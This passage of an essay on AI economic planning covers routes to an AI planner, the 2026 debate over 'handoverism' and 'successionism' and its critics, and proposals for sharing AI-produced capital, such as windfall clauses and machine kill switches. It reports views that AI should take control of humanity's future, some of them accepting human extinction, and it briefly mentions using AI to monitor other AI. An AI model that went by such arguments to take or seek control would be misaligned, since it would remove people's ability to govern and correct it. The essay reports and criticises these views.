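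Israel's kibbutzim, whose members traditionally owned nearly everything in common and received equal shares, are a useful comparison. The economist Ran Abramitzky found in *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* (2018) that the most skilled members were more likely to leave, because they could earn more elsewhere. Most kibbutzim moved away from equal pay after a financial crisis in the 1980s, but richer ones tended to keep it for longer. An AI planner that made a community much richer might also help it keep its members. But people who volunteer for such a community have also chosen neighbours who share their values, so their success would be weak evidence that a planner could serve people who disagree about what welfare means.

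The third route is closer to what is already happening. A few companies might expand until their AI systems planned much of the economy for private profit. If the public found this intolerable, a government could take over the systems and data and use them for a public purpose. Parson warns that this would be a revolutionary change and could bring violence. The software might also be unsuitable. A retailer's system may predict very well what Dan will buy on a Friday night, but nobody has trained it to find out whether the purchase improves his life or measure the harm from a factory's smoke.

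A government takeover would avoid one problem that stopped OGAS, because the data would already be in one place instead of spread across reluctant ministries. But it would also give its leader control of a complete planning system, and that person might keep the system loyal to them. It is therefore best to write the rules for a takeover in advance.

The narrower Capital Max, which directs only investment, might face less resistance. Parson notes that index funds and trading programs already allocate much capital automatically, so the change might mostly mean giving such software a different objective. Capital Max might outperform private investors where they have too much market power or make systematic mistakes. But it would also pay for things that benefit the public without earning a return, such as cleaner air, and somebody would have to cover that cost. A public investment fund could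 do so if its owners agreed.

### Handing over control by choice

All three of Parson's routes lead to a system that people control. In autumn 2026, people in the AI industry began to argue about the more drastic idea of letting AI take charge of humanity's future. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), part of a newsletter series on the subject, repeats two definitions by Scott Alexander. Successionism holds that AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth, even at people's expense. Handoverism holds that people should keep putting their own interests first, but that aligned AIs in positions of control might serve those interests best. Alexander finds handoverism plausible. Parekh adds that almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism.

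Alexander described five versions of a handover, which he called "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". The names suggest very different amounts of control. In political philosophy, for example, a night-watchman state does little more than protect people from violence and theft.

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) is a critical account of the people who hold such views. Some of them would accept human extinction if something better took humanity's place, and one essayist Teslo quotes calls humans a "bootloader" for AI. Others are resigned. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed and thought it still much better than everyone dying.

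A third group is hopeful. Teslo reads Alexander as favouring the version called "God". On this reading, if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied it was fully aligned, Alexander would rather let it choose a direction for itself and humanity than have people choose. This would go further than the AI planners Parson and Banks imagined, because citizens would no longer set the aim.

Teslo objects that it is unclear how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent. She also asks what democracy would mean afterwards, and at what point most of humanity would consent. She thinks the promised utopia is much closer to a dystopia. This is partly a matter of values, and someone who cares mainly about ending hunger and disease could reasonably disagree. Her point about consent is harder to answer, because if a few thousand engineers arrange the handover, they impose it on everyone else,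 even if it turns out well.

Teslo estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies supports some kind of handover, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. Her estimate is an impression from conversations and could easily be wrong, since she had been in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote the essay. She also cautions that the people building a technology are not especially good at predicting its effects on society.

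The heads of the companies soon joined the dispute. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported, citing Mills's sources, that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should give superintelligent systems some decision-making power. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) lists Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman among those who have warned against such a loss of control. Altman has called a gradual handover "a terrible idea".

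Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Dario Amodei called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Amodei wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that even an autocracy's greater efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a whole task, such as designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of praising human control without changing what they build.

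Amodei's distinction is useful, but it may not hold for a planner. Deciding how many nurses each clinic gets is a task, and so is forecasting what a tax would do. A country could hand an AI many such tasks, each for a sensible reason, and end up governed by it. Something like this has already happened with coding. The Straits Times reports that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September 2026, and this code helps produce the next model. Amodei acknowledges the danger in this case and thinks limits on how AI improves itself may be necessary.

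Dario Amodei has denied supporting a handover to AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer such support from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found that the denial matched what Amodei had consistently said in public. Outsiders cannot settle what he privately expects, and it matters less than whether any company has a workable alternative to a handover.

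Every plan Mowshowitz knows for keeping people in control of superintelligent AI seems to him either unstable or worse than a handover, except not building it. Boaz Barak wants people to use AI to monitor and control other AI, so that aligned systems stay ahead of misaligned ones. He agrees that this will fail at the present rate of progress, and doesn't know a good way to limit that rate. Mowshowitz may be too quick to conclude that no good plan exists, since researchers have seriously looked for one for only a few years. But if Mowshowitz is right, a superintelligent planner that people could still correct would also be unstable, and the choice would be between a handover and a less capable machine such as Max.

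### Sharing the machines instead

People may be able to share in what machines produce without a planner. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks proposals for doing this by how much control they give ordinary people over capital, meaning the machines, buildings and companies that would generate most income once AI can do most work.

| Proposal | What people receive | What people control |
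|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | Nothing |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the government | Their vote for a government that taxes and regulates the owners |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from shares the state owns | Their vote for a government that is also a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | Their votes as shareholders |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Shares and particular machines | Those votes, and a device that can stop or redirect the machines |

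A windfall clause would make the philanthropy more dependable. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that an AI company sign a binding promise, before it knows whether it will succeed, to give away part of any profits that are enormous relative to the world economy. Signing costs little while such profits seem unlikely. Suppose a company promised half of all profits above 1% of world output, which is $1.2 trillion today. If it made $3 trillion in a year, it would owe $900 billion, or about $108 for each person in the world. That would help the poorest considerably but would not replace anyone's wages unless the economy grew far larger. The company might also try to renegotiate, as OpenAI did with its limit on investors' returns.

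Trammell and Ho think it may be too pessimistic to expect states to stop paying people whose work they no longer need. Nearly every developed country already supports large groups whose labour it doesn't value much, especially the old. They compare this to taxation, which survives partly because everyone who pays also helps fund the courts that punish anyone who doesn't. But they understand why people would want a stronger guarantee than the continued good behaviour of the wealthy.

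Shares would give people more security than cash, but people could buy them with a basic income. Trammell and Ho give several reasons why a state might still hand out shares directly. People might save too little. If a few owners controlled most of the machines, they could threaten everyone else, so widespread ownership would protect even people who didn't care about it. A large public fund could also invest more cheaply than millions of small savers.

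The kill switches are meant to restore the power to strike, since a citizen could use one to stop part of production even after robots had taken her job. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea sounds cartoonish and that devices for disabling vital equipment would be very dangerous. A government could also confiscate the switches, or frighten people out of using them. But this is the only proposal on their list that would give people physical control of the machines that doesn't depend on the state.

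All of these arrangements leave people in charge of the economy, at least formally, and none requires agreement on a definition of welfare. They also leave out much of what made a planner attractive. A family living next to the mill would receive dividends from it but still breathe its smoke. Governments could deal with the smoke through ordinary taxes and rules, perhaps with an AI adviser. This would provide a good part of what Pigovian Max promises and leave the final decision to people.

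### What the public would accept

Much of the American public already distrusts the AI industry. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Castro cites, 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community and only 14% were comfortable with having one nearby. Money seems to be a large part of the reason, since 77% worried that data centres would raise the price of electricity. A planner that lowered people's bills might be more popular than the companies that would have to build it. But Williams describes the idea of handing over control as extremely unpopular outside a few communities around San Francisco and Berkeley.

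Public hostility would seriously hinder adopting a planner by vote or building its data centres. It would do less to prevent a gradual handover, because there may never be a single decision to vote on. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Voters who objected by then might not know which decision to reverse.

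Some of the people building AI might welcome public opposition. Mowshowitz quotes Teslo as saying that some of them want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. A company that fears being overtaken has good reason to prefer a law that also binds its rivals.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations will slow its effects even without a ban, because the pace will depend more on how fast they change than on what the technology can do. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with answers that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. A planner would have to do both kinds of task. A computer can check that a delivery schedule keeps within the supply of lorries,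 but not whether closing a village clinic was right.

If they are right, a country could have an AI capable of planning its economy decades before its hospitals, courts and ministries were ready to rely on it. That would leave time to run small trials and decide who should control the system. But slow-moving organisations delay AI only while it has to work through them. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to favour companies that leave people out of decisions, and a new company run by AI would have no staff to retrain and no old habits to change. It would still need permits, a grid connection and willing customers, and people could set conditions on all of those.
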